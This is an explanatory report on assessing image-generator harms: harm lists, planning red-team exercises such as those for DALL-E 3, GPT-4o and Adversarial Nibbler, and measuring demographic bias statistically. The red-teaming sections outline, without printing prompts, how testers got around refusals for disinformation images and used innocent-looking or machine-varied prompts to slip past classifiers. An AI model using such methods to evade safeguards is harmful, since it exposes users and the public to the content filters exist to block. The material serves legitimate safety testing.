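The list helps assessors find harms that don't show in the pictures. Bird and colleagues left out environmental damage for lack of space, and a content policy need not mention a badly vetted dataset from a supplier. But NIST wrote the list for text, sound and video as well as pictures, so an assessor of an image service has to adapt it. Confabulation, for instance, is mostly a problem for text, as NIST notes, because users of an image generator may want it to invent things.

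NIST also restricted the list to risks for which evidence existed in 2024. This keeps out speculation, but an assessor of a new feature has to think about harms that nobody has had the chance to document.

### One portrait, four classifications

In an invented case, an accountant uploads a photograph of herself and asks for a portrait in a grey suit for her firm's website. The service returns a picture of her in lingerie, in a suggestive pose. The table shows where each scheme would put this picture. The last column is an inference from the labels.

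| Scheme | Classification | Who would probably have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Bird and colleagues | Sexual images, under harmful misuse; also gender bias, under discrimination | The staff who enforce the rules on users; also the team that trains the model |
| Zhang and colleagues | Borderline pornography | The team that runs the filter on finished images |
| Google | Failure through benign use | The model's developers |
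| NIST | Obscene, degrading or abusive content; also harmful bias | Depends on the label |

Bird and colleagues say that misuse can be unintentional, but a moderator who sees a case filed under "harmful misuse" might well warn or suspend the accountant. NIST's labels carry a similar danger. In a footnote, NIST suggests one possible way to group its 12 risks, placing obscene content under misuse by humans and harmful bias under technical failures. Someone who chose the obscene content label would look for a person to blame when there isn't one.

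The T2I-RiskyPrompt label describes the picture correctly and directs attention to a filter that should have stopped it. It doesn't record that the accountant asked for a suit, or that the same thing might seldom happen to her male colleagues. The benchmark would not have found the problem either, because all its prompts are risky. *InGuard* (2026) reports that most benchmarks of this kind release only risky prompts.

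Google's classification works best here because the service is at fault. If a colleague had uploaded the accountant's photograph and asked for exactly this picture, Google would classify it as misuse, and the provider should act against the colleague's account as well as repair the filter. The T2I-RiskyPrompt label would stay the same. An assessor therefore needs to record the request, and whether the person shown agreed to it, along with the image.

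### Omissions, untestable entries and double counting

Lists that start from content policies tend to leave out bias and labour. Content policies mainly set out what users may not do, and a user who asks for a picture of a doctor and gets a white man has not broken a rule. Harms to workers, such as an illustrator losing a commission or a moderator having nightmares, are not visible in the images. Zhang and colleagues explain that they concentrated on content that offends users, creates legal liability for companies or provokes public controversy. Those are reasonable concerns for a provider, but they do not cover the concerns of illustrators and moderators.

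The omission of bias is easy to correct, because *T2ISafety* (2025), another benchmark, covers fairness by race, age and gender as well as toxicity and privacy. Assessing effects on labour requires evidence from outside the service, such as surveys of illustrators' income.

Broad lists of harms include entries that have no established test. In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) gathered more than 200 safety evaluations published between January 2018 and December 2023. The great majority assessed only text, and few dealt with images. For some combinations of risk and medium, they found no evaluations.

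Even where tests for a harm exist, they may cover only a small part of it. Rauh and colleagues found 95 evaluations of representational harm and toxic content, and 23% of them measured the association between gender, treated as male or female, and occupation. One such test tells an assessor nothing about bias involving religion or disability, so it isn't enough to tick off "bias" on a list of harms.

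If an assessment leaves out harms that cannot be tested, readers may think those risks don't exist. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) left out abstract risks that a picture could not reliably show, which is reasonable for an image benchmark.

Splitting the entry for a broad harm, such as destabilising a country, makes part of it testable. A tester can find out whether a service will produce a realistic photograph of officials stuffing a ballot box, but no number of generated pictures will show whether the service is destabilising a country. The assessor can test the first part and mark the rest as untested, noting what evidence would help.

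Overlapping categories cause another kind of error, double counting. About one-sixth of the prompts in T2I-RiskyPrompt have two or more labels, and 558 prompts count as both bloody and terrifying. Adding up the subcategories would give at least 7,500 prompts instead of 6,432. NIST's suggested grouping puts data privacy in all three of its groups, and Bird and colleagues acknowledge that their categories also overlap.

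Tighter definitions help only a little, since a picture of a stabbing is both violent and disturbing. The assessor can give each image every label that applies, as Li and colleagues did with incidents, provided that the total is the number of images, not labels.

### When to start testing

An entry is ready for testing when it states what the harm is, who suffers it, whether it requires a malicious user, who would have to fix it, and how somebody will test for it. The entry should say if no test exists, and describe the worst plausible outcome in a sentence. *InGuard* observes that existing benchmarks record which risks a prompt carries and how often it elicits them, but not how severe each risk is, so an assessor can't get severity from them.

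To check the list for missing harms, the assessor can take 50 incident reports that weren't used to write it and try to match each one to a harm on the list. If every incident fits, testing can begin. If one doesn't, the assessor adds the missing harm and tries another 50 reports. If the reports are a random sample and all 50 fit, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of reported incidents fall outside the list.

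A second check covers some of the slow-building harms that don't appear in incident reports. The assessor draws a grid with the six groups from Bird and colleagues down the side and Google's two routes to harm, deliberate misuse and innocent use, across the top. Each of the 12 boxes needs a harm or a written reason for leaving it empty. For example, the box for data subjects and innocent use might contain a private medical photograph that the model reproduces from its training data.

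An assessor who has passed both checks should start, even though the list will be incomplete. Red teams will find harms that nobody wrote down, probably more than the assessor would find by reading for another month.

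## Planning and running adversarial tests

Two companies have described in some detail how they carry out red teaming, the adversarial testing that follows the listing of harms. In November 2024, Ahmad and colleagues described OpenAI's procedure for working with outside testers. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) followed two months later and drew on more than 80 red teaming operations at Microsoft. The two accounts cover both text and image generators. They come from people describing their own employer's work, so they are better evidence of how companies test than of how well the testing works.

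### Choosing the questions

Ahmad and colleagues recommend starting each area of testing with a hypothesis that states what the risk is, who it would harm, and who or what would cause it. An instruction such as "test for harassment" is too vague to be much use.

Suppose a provider is about to launch a feature that puts people from separate photographs into one picture. Testers might hypothesize that a stalker could use it to fake a holiday photo with a former partner, and that the partner's family would believe it.

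Microsoft's red team starts with the possible consequences and works backwards to how someone could cause them. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that this is more likely to produce useful findings than starting with attack techniques. In the stalking example, testers using this approach ask how convincing the fake holiday looks and whether the service accepts a photograph of someone who hasn't consented. Testers who started with techniques might spend a week defeating a nudity filter that the stalker would never trigger.

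The organisers also have to decide whom the testers should imitate. Microsoft's testers play both attackers and ordinary users who get a harmful image by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think such an image is probably worse when a user gets it by accident than when someone deliberately evades the safeguards to get it, and they complain that most safety research assumes an attacker.

At OpenAI, employees generally set the first priorities because they know what the new model can do and have seen early results. Outside testers then narrow or widen the scope. But employees who overlooked a harm while building a feature will probably overlook it again when they write the test questions. Leaving perhaps a fifth of the testers' time unassigned would partly correct for this.

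A red team isn't needed for a harm that already has a reliable standard test. Running the test is cheaper and allows comparison with other models.

### Recruiting the testers

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises on text generators and found three kinds of team: hand-picked experts, crowds, and language models that attack other language models. Two of the expert exercises lasted six to seven months before release, while crowd members typically spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task.

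That difference affected what they found. Some testers with little time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and did not try harder ones. A thousand hurried testers may therefore find fewer kinds of harm than one would expect from so many people.

The right experts depend on the product. OpenAI prioritized fields such as natural science and cybersecurity for GPT-4, a text generator, but looked more for experience with disinformation and with bias in pictures for DALL-E 3. The feature that combines photographs would call for someone who works with stalking victims, and perhaps a family lawyer who knows what kind of picture appears in custody disputes.

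Employees can start testing early and can test things that a company may not legally be able to show outsiders. Outsiders bring knowledge that the company lacks and have less reason to play down what they find. Feffer and colleagues point out that an internal team's conflict of interest may keep it from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while an external team that does recommend it usually has no power to enforce the recommendation. They suggest mixing the two, but only with some way of making the recommendations public.

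### Choosing the version and the interface

Testers can only find faults in the version they are given. The table follows the four levels of access that Ahmad and colleagues describe.

| Version | What testers can learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | What the model can do at all, early enough to influence its training | How the finished service behaves; the final model may also be more capable |
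| Early model with some safeguards | Whether the model's own refusals work | The effect of filters that engineers have yet to add |
| Nearly finished service with its filters | Gaps in the filters, before the public can use them | The effect of account suspensions and other enforcement |
| Released service | How everything works together for real users | Nothing about the service, but users may find the faults first |

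An organiser who can run only one round of testing should usually test the nearly finished service, since most failures found at that stage would otherwise reach users. The exception is a model with a new ability, which should be tested earlier, while the developers can still change the model if the ability turns out to be dangerous.

The choice of interface also affects the test. Testers can run prompts in bulk through direct API access, or use the consumer product to see what a user would experience. They can also use a special testing platform that displays several results side by side, with set questions to answer about them.

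Generating several images per prompt makes rare failures much easier to find. If a prompt produces a forbidden image one time in twenty, a tester who generates one image has a 5% chance of seeing the failure, compared with 46% for 12 images and 92% for 50. To probe an image generator for gender bias, Microsoft's team generated 50 images per prompt and labelled them by hand.

### Instructions and the testers' welfare

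Testers need to know what the model can do, which safeguards exist, how the interface works, which risks have priority and how to record their findings. Deciding how much more direction to give them is difficult. Detailed instructions steer everyone towards problems the organisers already suspect, but Feffer and colleagues observe that vague instructions can produce findings with little relevance to real use.

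Organisers can ease this conflict by letting testers explore freely for the first few days before giving them the list of priorities, so that the testers form their own ideas first.

Adversarial testing can also harm testers, who have to think like abusers and look at the results. Ahmad and colleagues recommend informed consent, fair pay and mental health support. Demand for such support may be greater than organisers expect. In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) paid for a counsellor at one of four universities where students tested image generators, and roughly 39% of the students there used the service.

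### Recording the findings

OpenAI usually asks testers to record each prompt and its result, the type of harm, a risk level and the reasons for that level. Testers of image generators should also record any uploaded picture, the version of the service, the date and the number of attempts.

A forbidden image that appeared on the second try is a different finding from one that took 200 tries, but testers can easily forget the number of attempts because failed ones feel like wasted time. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that even after a team has found a prompt that produces something harmful, it may not know how often that prompt or a similar one would work, or why it worked. An interface that automatically saves every attempt at least gives the team a record of how many it made.

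The organisers should restrict who can read the test records, because a good description of a failure can serve as instructions for repeating it.

After the exercise, somebody has to compare each finding with the content policy, which takes judgement. The faked holiday picture of two people having dinner by the sea, for example, contains nothing sexual or violent, so there may be no rule against it. If there isn't, the provider has to write a new rule or change what the service does. Ahmad and colleagues treat this decision as a normal part of the process.

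At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams are responsible for addressing them. This separation is sensible because testers who also have to fix the faults may become reluctant to find more. But findings can easily get lost in the handoff between teams. Feffer and colleagues list questions for planning an exercise, including who will carry out each fix and how to check that it worked.

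### Turning findings into repeatable tests

A red team tests one version of a service, which the provider may change within weeks. OpenAI therefore turns some red-team findings into automated tests that it can rerun on later versions.

Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 had revealed gaps involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts, using the testers' prompts as examples. ChatGPT rewrote users' requests before passing them to DALL-E 3, and a classifier based on GPT-4 checked whether ChatGPT had refused each unacceptable request or rewritten it acceptably. This test was quick and took little computation because it ended before DALL-E 3 drew anything, but for the same reason it could not detect forbidden images that came from acceptable text.

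A test made from old findings can also be falsely reassuring, because engineers may fix those particular examples without fixing the underlying weakness. One precaution is to hide a third of the findings from the engineers. If the repaired service passes on the examples they saw but fails on the hidden ones, they have fixed only the examples.

Microsoft repeats the cycle of attack and repair several times. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a repair can introduce new risks, so each round should include the old tests as well as new ones.

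### DALL-E 3 in 2023

OpenAI's staff and outside testers examined DALL-E 3 at several points in its development. The system card names 16 outside testers. They had access through both the API and ChatGPT. The safeguards on the two differed in some cases, so the same request could give different results.

The exercise had four main areas of concern:

- biological, chemical and weapons risks
- misinformation and disinformation
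- sexual images, including ones that the user had not asked for
- bias and representation

When testers tried to create disinformation, the service refused many requests for misleading realistic pictures or produced unconvincing ones. The testers were able to get around both obstacles and obtained realistic images of fictitious events, including political events.

The testers also tried to make official documents with DALL-E 3. It had limited ability to produce convincing ones, and they concluded that other software was still more effective. This finding was more useful than most of those in the DALL-E 2 card because it compared the model with the tools forgers already had. But like Google's later finding about Imagen 3, it is too old to be reassuring about current services.

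The early version sometimes produced suggestive images, especially of women, from harmless prompts. It also tended to show people who looked white, female and young. Testers found little risk from its pictures of weapons.

The work on public figures shows how different sources of evidence can support each other. The testers found that the early version sometimes drew public figures whom the prompt had not named. An early trial with users confirmed the problem. About 3,500 images, just under 2.6%, contained public figures. OpenAI added filters and ran two tests. In the first, GPT-4 wrote 500 prompts asking for public figures. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the early version's images and in none of the launch version's. The second test used 500 prompts from the trial that were likely to produce public figures, and about 0.7% still did.

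The prompts from real users exposed failures that the artificial prompts did not, even though the users' requests were less direct. The difference is only three or four cases and could be chance, but it is a reason to include real prompts in a test whenever they are available.

OpenAI wrote that red teaming "is not intended to be a comprehensive assessment" of a model's risks. The system card is consistent with this, since it describes what testers managed to produce but not how many attempts they made.

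### GPT-4o's image generator in 2025

OpenAI first ran internal tests of what GPT-4o's image generator could do, then used the results to choose priority topics for outside testers. These testers came from OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, a pool of experts it calls on for such work, and from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. They worked through the priority topics and could also devise their own ways around the safeguards.

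OpenAI then turned thousands of their conversations with the service into an automated test. It measured how often the safeguards let through a forbidden image and how often they blocked a permitted request. A second test used thousands of conversations that a program had generated from the content policy.

The two tests gave similar results overall. With every safeguard switched on, 2.9% of the human testers' conversations led to a violation, compared with 2.5% of the generated ones. This made OpenAI more confident that its policies worked consistently.

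The results for particular harms are less reassuring about generated tests, because people were evidently better at finding weak points in two areas. For sexual content, the human conversations succeeded 2.1% of the time and the generated ones 0.8%. For violent, abusive or hateful images, the figures were 4.8% and 3.2%.

The human testers found the harder cases in the areas they explored, but the program covered areas they had mostly ignored. For example, the testers contributed only 25 examples on instructions for illegal activities, compared with 309 from the program. Even if all 25 had been harmless, the true failure rate for such prompts could have been as high as 11%.

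OpenAI has published less about the human testers of DALL-E 3's much more capable successors than about those who tested DALL-E 3. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes an automated adversarial test and mentions one outside expert, who judged images related to biological weapons. The card for Images 2.5 reports a fixed set of adversarial prompts and describes no external exercise, though OpenAI may have held one without publishing it.

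### Adversarial Nibbler

In most company exercises, testers look for ways a user could deliberately extract forbidden images. In Adversarial Nibbler, a public competition, participants looked for prompts that seem harmless but produce harmful images. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes the competition's first round, which ran from July to October 2023.

Anyone could type a prompt and see up to 12 images from DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, in random order and without the models' names. Participants who spotted a harmful image could submit it and answer four questions about the approach they used, what the image really showed, the type of harm and the group it targeted. The site also saved attempts that participants didn't submit.

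Of the 214 people who tried at least one prompt, 88 submitted a total of 1,518 pairs of prompts and images. One participant tried about 7,000 prompts and made more than a third of the submissions, so the researchers analyzed only a sample of that person's entries. Judging by visits to the website, about 58% of participants were in North America, 21% in Asia, 13% in Europe, 7% in Latin America and hardly any in Africa.

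Fourteen professional raters checked the submissions, with five rating each one. Participants earned points for each rater who found the prompt safe and the image unsafe, and a bonus for variety. This scoring rewarded images that everybody would recognise as harmful, which may help explain why 55% of submissions involved sexual images. That percentage is therefore an unreliable measure of what the models do worst.

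The raters largely agreed with the participants about sexual images but not about stereotypes. Participants reported 821 sexual images, and at least three of the five raters saw sexual content in 769 submissions. Participants reported 407 stereotypes, but a majority of raters saw a stereotype in only three submissions.

Quaye, Parrish and colleagues suspect that people's backgrounds strongly influence what they see as a stereotype, and the raters were probably less diverse than the participants. Some participants may also have submitted weak examples to earn points. An organiser who kept only the findings that most raters confirmed would have discarded nearly all the exercise's findings about stereotypes.

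The researchers also compared the raters' judgements with safety labels from a set of classifiers. They counted an item as unsafe unless at least three raters called it safe.

| | Prompts | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Both called it safe | 43.9% | 25.7% |
| Both called it unsafe | 14.8% | 60.6% |
| Only the people called it unsafe | 32.8% | 9.9% |
| Only the classifiers called it unsafe | 8.6% | 3.7% |

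The classifiers and the people disagreed about 41% of the prompts and 14% of the images. The classifiers missed more than two-thirds of the prompts that people considered unsafe and about one in seven of the unsafe images. The figures for prompts may be too high, because the raters assessed each prompt along with its picture, and a shocking picture could make an innocent prompt look worse.

These rates apply to prompts that people chose because they looked harmless, and classifiers would do better on blunt requests. But the gap between the two columns is a strong reason to check the finished picture. It also means that an automated red-teaming program that relies on such classifiers to judge its results will miss some of the failures it causes.

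### Testers in Ghana, Nigeria and India

Rastogi and colleagues used almost the same interface as Adversarial Nibbler but recruited testers in places the competition had barely reached. They worked with universities in Cape Coast in Ghana, Kano in Nigeria, and Mangalore and Phagwara in India, avoiding the capitals and largest cities.

Before testing began, the students attended workshops on AI safety and discussed which local symbols and customs an image model might get wrong. Teaching staff supervised them for 12 weeks and checked their submissions, and the researchers gave feedback every week. In total, 524 people found 26,139 failures.

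Some failures do not fit existing lists of harms. Rastogi and colleagues mention violations of religious norms, disregard for local customs and ominous symbols. At a workshop in Nigeria, for example, participants objected to a generated picture of a cat's eye because cats are associated with witchcraft, though a rater in California would almost certainly have marked it safe.

The harm from a picture of cats' eyes depends on who sees it, so a single worldwide list of forbidden content can't account for it. A provider can't reasonably ban such pictures everywhere or count each one as a content policy failure, but it could still use the finding, for instance by keeping the image out of an advertisement or a children's book for that region.

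The total may be somewhat unreliable. Each university had agreed to produce about 5,000 prompts, and the students in Ghana and Nigeria were paid per prompt, so they had a reason to submit doubtful cases. Their own supervisors checked the submissions, whereas Adversarial Nibbler used independent raters.

The method was fairly cheap. Payments averaged $120 to $150 per person, or roughly $3 per recorded failure, not counting the researchers' own time. A large provider could easily afford to repeat the exercise in 20 more countries.

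### What people and programs do best

Programs can produce far more prompts than people can, but those prompts may not be varied. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), automated methods have tended either to repeat known successful attacks or to invent new ones that fail. The company's researchers tried to correct this by rewarding an attacking model for making attempts that differed from its earlier ones.

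Another approach is to have language models write variations on prompts written by people. *From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) started with 1,000 prompts from Adversarial Nibbler, split equally among prompts for sexual, violent, hateful and biased images. Four language models wrote variations on them, which gave 27,650 new prompts and more than 138,000 images.

The new prompts produced unsafe images about as often as the human-written ones, at rates between 12% and 36% depending on which of three automatic detectors was used. They also mentioned 535 different places, compared with 58 in the original set.

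Variety did increase, but the count of 535 places overstates the change because many of them appeared only rarely. The researchers also report that Shannon entropy, which accounts for how evenly the mentions are spread, rose from 5.28 to 7.48. This is equivalent to going from about 39 equally common places to about 179. The new set was also nearly 28 times as large, and the researchers had told the language models to vary the geography.

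The success rates are harder to interpret because two of the three detectors look for nudity or sexual content, while three-quarters of the original prompts concerned other harms. The experiment also used older models, including DALL-E 2. A language model can add the name of a Ghanaian town to a prompt, but somebody from that town is more likely to notice details that would offend people there, such as a funeral cloth at a wedding.

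Practitioners describe a similar division of labour between human experts and automation. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teaming in organisations, one participant argued that human experts have to supply the first examples and principles in any field where no data exist. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that language models can judge simple matters, such as whether something is sexually explicit, but are unreliable in specialised subjects. Bullwinkel's team uses automation to try many variations and to repeat an attack often enough to estimate how frequently it works.

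On this evidence, a sensible plan is to let people find the first failures, have programs vary and repeat them, and then have people check a sample of the results, including images that the automatic judge labeled safe.

### Whether red teaming is security theatre

Feffer and colleagues argue that there is no agreement on what red teaming involves, so it comes close to security theatre when companies and governments present it as the answer to every worry about AI. Security theatre means precautions that reassure people without making them much safer.

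The six exercises in the study differed in their goals, access, teams and amounts of time. Only half resulted in published examples of the harmful behaviour testers found, and none came with a full account of its cost. All six revealed problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Withholding it may have been unnecessary if the developers fixed the problems, but they often published too little about the fixes for outsiders to tell.

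Red-teaming exercises still vary. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts earlier exercises by the testers' expertise, by whether they worked alone or in teams, and by size, from fewer than 100 people to more than 1,000. A company could describe any of these exercises as "red teaming".

The six cases all concerned text generators, but the criticism also applies to image services. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o exercise gives the number of examples for each type of harm, but not how many people took part or how long they worked. If the testers found no problems in some area, a reader can't tell whether the service is safe there or the testers spent little time on it.

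Defenders of red teaming can reply that it is meant to discover failures and that other methods should measure how often they occur. Bullwinkel and colleagues make this distinction between red teaming and safety benchmarks. Feffer and colleagues themselves found that in every case the red team had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

The reply is right about discovery, but it limits what anyone can conclude from a red team's numbers. The students in Ghana, Nigeria and India recorded about 17 times as many failures as the first round of Adversarial Nibbler. The increase reflects more testers, payment and close supervision, and can't be used to judge whether image models had become worse. The choice of prompts can also matter more than how hostile the testers are. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o's image generator on prompts meant to reflect real use, 6.8%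 led to a violation, more than twice the share for the red team's prompts.

The reply doesn't excuse poor reporting, though. Providers have a good reason to keep successful prompts secret, but not to withhold the number of testers, the hours they worked, the version they tested or the risks they never examined. Feffer and colleagues specifically ask providers to report the unexamined risks, and consider the costs fairly safe to publish as well.

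They also want organisers to state in advance how much risk they will accept. For the feature that combines photographs, the provider might write down before testing that it will postpone the launch if any tester can make a convincing holiday picture from a stranger's social media photographs. If the provider sets the limit only after seeing the results, it will be tempted to choose one that the feature already meets.

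## Measuring bias in the images

A red team can find a stereotype, but it takes a count to establish how strong the stereotype is. The DALL-E 2 system card had pictures of white male executives and no percentages. To get a percentage, an assessor usually goes through five steps:

1. Write prompts that name a role or situation but leave the person's identity open, such as "a photo of an engineer". Use several wordings for each role.
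2. Generate many images for each prompt at the service's default settings, and keep them all.
3. Label the people shown, for example by apparent sex, age or skin tone.
4. Choose a reference distribution, meaning the share of the images that each group ought to have.
5. Compute the gap between the images and the reference.

### Computing the gap

Total variation distance is a standard measure of this gap. The assessor takes the difference between each group's share of the images (p) and its share of the reference (q), ignores the sign, adds up the differences and halves the total:

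distance = ½ × Σ |p − q|

The result is 0 if the two distributions match and 1 if they have no group in common.

Suppose 92 of 100 "engineer" images show men, and the reference is 60% men and 40% women. The shares of men and women each differ from the reference by 0.32. Half the sum of these differences is 0.32, which means that 32 of the 100 images would have to show a woman instead of a man to match the reference.

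Another 100 images would give a slightly different count. The 95% confidence interval for the share of men runs from about 85% to 96%, so the distance could plausibly be anything from 0.25 to 0.36, which is large even at the low end.

Small samples are much less informative. One of DALL-E 2's red teamers told WIRED in 2022 that all eight attempts with prompts such as one for an angry man had produced images of men of colour. The 95% confidence interval for that result starts near 63%, so the model could do this anywhere from about two times in three to almost every time.

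Whether the result is evidence of bias depends on what it is compared with. If about 85% of the world's men are men of colour, a model that chose men at random from the world's population would produce eight men of colour out of eight 27% of the time. But DALL-E 2 mostly produced white people when a prompt didn't specify race. If a plain request for a man produced a man of colour 20% of the time, all eight images would show one by chance about once in 400,000 tries. The best comparison for a stereotype like this one is therefore the same model's output for the same prompt without the word "angry". The red teamer presumably chose prompts that looked likely to fail, so the result doesn't show how common such stereotypes were.

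### Three early studies

In *DALL-Eval*, Cho, Zala and Bansal (2022) tested the openly available models minDALL-E, Karlo and Stable Diffusion 1.4. They combined 83 professions with "a man", "a woman" and "a person", added three prompts without a profession, and generated nine images for each of the 252 prompts. Software labelled the images. They measured bias as the mean absolute deviation from equal shares, which for two groups equals the total variation distance. On gender, minDALL-E scored 0.20, Karlo 0.35 and Stable Diffusion 0.36, where 0.5 would mean that every prompt produced images of only one sex.

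The first of those scores is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. The distance can't fall below zero, so chance variation in either direction counts as a gap. A model that was equally likely to draw a man or a woman would still score 0.14 on average with nine images per prompt, and 0.04 with 100.

Scores for different numbers of groups are also hard to compare. With ten groups, the mean absolute deviation is a fifth of the total variation distance. Cho and colleagues sorted skin into ten tones and got mean absolute deviations of about 0.17 for all three models. These scores make skin tone look like a smaller problem than gender, but they are equivalent to a total variation distance of about 0.85, out of a maximum of 0.9, because nearly all the faces fell on one or two middle tones.

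For *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) generated 100 Stable Diffusion images for each of ten occupations and compared them with US labour statistics. They found that the model often exaggerated existing imbalances. Their software classed 99% of the pictured software developers as white, compared with 56% of real US software developers. It classed every pictured housekeeper, nurse and flight attendant as female, although women were only a slight majority of real flight attendants.

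Those percentages are rough. The labels came from CLIP, a component that Stable Diffusion itself uses to interpret prompts, and the only racial categories were white, Black and Asian. The labour statistics, by contrast, record how people describe themselves. These problems could explain a gap of five points but not a gap as large as 43.

*Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) compared DALL-E 2 with two versions of Stable Diffusion across 146 occupations. The paper's first version drew on more than 96,000 images. One test used software to caption each image and counted the captions that mentioned a man or a woman. Women made up 38% of these mentions for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for version 2 and 20% for DALL-E 2. The corresponding US workforce was 47% female.

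### Models from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have found that skews persist in newer models, but not always in the same direction. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested two commercial models with four prompts that named no occupation: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone". Each model produced 400 photorealistic images per prompt. Software classed 94% of the people in images from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image as women, and 71% of those from OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 as men. It classed about 96% of the people from both models as white, and no one in Google's 1,600 images as Black or Asian.

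The share of men in GPT Image 1.5's images depended heavily on the prompt's wording. It was 99% for "a human being" but only 28% for "someone". Pooling the four prompts hides this, because the skews partly cancel out. The distance from equal shares is 0.21 for the pooled prompts, but averages 0.32 when computed for each prompt separately. An assessor should compute the distance for each prompt before averaging.

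Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, tested four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations, with five prompt wordings and 20 images per wording. Men appeared in 77.0% of the images from version 1.5, 77.3% from version 2.1, 81.0% from SDXL and 70.1% from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The 20 occupations average about 50% men in the US workforce figures they used. Social workers were one of the worst cases, with women making up 82% of the actual workforce but 22% of the social workers in version 2.1's images.

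Gupta and Brown conclude that bias increased up to SDXL and then fell part of the way back. Their images support this, but they generated all of them at 512 × 512 pixels, and SDXL is designed for larger images. The low resolution might explain some of SDXL's poor result.

Two of their other findings are weaker. They report that men appeared in 57.6% of images for ten historically female occupations. But one of the ten, "cleaner", is 54% male by their own reference, and without it men appeared in about 54% of the images. They also found that newer versions were more sensitive to the wording of the prompt. But with 20 images per wording, chance alone would spread the results by about ten percentage points for an occupation with a true share of 70% men, and the sensitivity they measured averaged between 9.6 and 13.3 points. Chance has more effect when the true share is near 50%, so a fairer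 model would look more sensitive even if it wasn't. Balestri's 400 images per wording are much better evidence that wording matters.

Gupta and Brown also made 100 images with OpenAI's GPT-image-1, 20 for each of five occupations. Men made up 80% of the programmers in these images, compared with 97% to 100% in those from the Stable Diffusion versions. This suggests that GPT-image-1 is less skewed, but with only 20 images per occupation, the margin of error is up to 20 points either way.

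Studies disagree about sex bias. *BiasIG* (2026) reports that seven of eight open models, including SDXL, were fairly balanced between the sexes but did badly on racial diversity. In *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, Flux-1 drew men in 98% of images for high-income occupations and 79% for low-income ones. The prompts probably account for much of the disagreement, since a list heavy with pilots and mechanics will produce more men than one about people in general. Studies find a lack of racial variety more consistently. Gupta and Brown's software classed 57% of the people from Stable Diffusion 1.5 as white, and 62% of those from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

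Some studies report only whether a skew is statistically significant. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) did this for 30 professions, with 50 images per profession from each model. At that sample size, a skew of 33 men out of 50 is significant, and so is 50 out of 50, although the second is much larger. Across 120 such tests, about six would be significant by chance even if every model were balanced. Reporting the size of the gap with its confidence interval is more useful.

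### Choosing the reference

The choice of reference affects the result more than anything else in the procedure. The table shows three possible distances for the same set of 100 engineer images, 92 of which show men.

| Reference | Men in the reference | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| US engineers in 2023 | 84% | 0.08 |
| The 60% in the example above | 60% | 0.32 |
| Equal shares, or roughly the world population | 50% | 0.42 |

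The choice of reference can change which of two models appears less biased. In Gupta and Brown's test, 35% of the nurses generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 were men, compared with 42% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The newer model is closer to equal shares of men and women (a difference of 0.08, compared with 0.15) but further from the US workforce, where 13% of nurses are men (0.29, compared with 0.22). The gap of seven men in 100 images could be due to chance, but even if it is real, the two references rank the models in opposite orders.

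Comparing a model's images with workforce statistics shows whether the model exaggerates real disparities. But this treats the present workforce as the standard, and it requires choosing a country and a definition of each occupation. US statistics put women at about 29% of janitors and 89% of maids, so Gupta and Brown used a weighted average for "cleaner".

Equal shares require no data, and they suit someone who thinks a picture should not discourage girls from becoming engineers. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder expressed this view in The Daily Beast's *Image generators like DALL-E are mimicking our worst biases*, asking what was wrong with reflecting a better world than the existing one. Equal shares are harder to justify for race, because nobody has a good reason to want exactly a tenth of all faces in each of ten skin tones.

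In July 2022, OpenAI chose the world's population as the demographic target for DALL-E 2's images of people. This makes sense for a worldwide service, but a Norwegian who asks for a local fire crew would get a picture that looks wrong. OpenAI later conceded that its target for DALL-E 3 might not match the make-up of any particular culture.

No calculation can settle this disagreement, so an assessor should publish the raw counts and report the distance from at least two references. Some findings hold whichever reference is used. Women made up 1% to 18% of the scientists in images from the four Stable Diffusion versions, far below their 48% share of US scientists, their share of the world population, or an equal share.

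### Who labels the people

Software can label 8,000 faces overnight, but its mistakes may look like bias in the image generator. Balestri cites *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit which found that commercial software misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women more than 30% of the time. Suppose a generator draws 50 men and 50 darker-skinned women, and the software labels 30% of the women as men. The software will then count 65 men, and the measured distance from equal shares will be 0.15 when the true distance is zero.

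Accuracy also varies between programs. In a comparison by Cho and colleagues, BLIP-2 labelled gender correctly 82% of the time and CLIP 66%. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, and one of them checked 50 images by hand and agreed with 48 of the labels. This is reassuring about their overall finding, but a sample of 50 is compatible with an error rate as high as 13%, which matters for occupations where the count was close to half.

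A generated person has no actual gender or ethnicity, so a label can only record how the picture looks to someone. Luccioni and colleagues argue that there is therefore no correct answer for either software or people to find, and that forcing each face into a fixed category can itself do harm.

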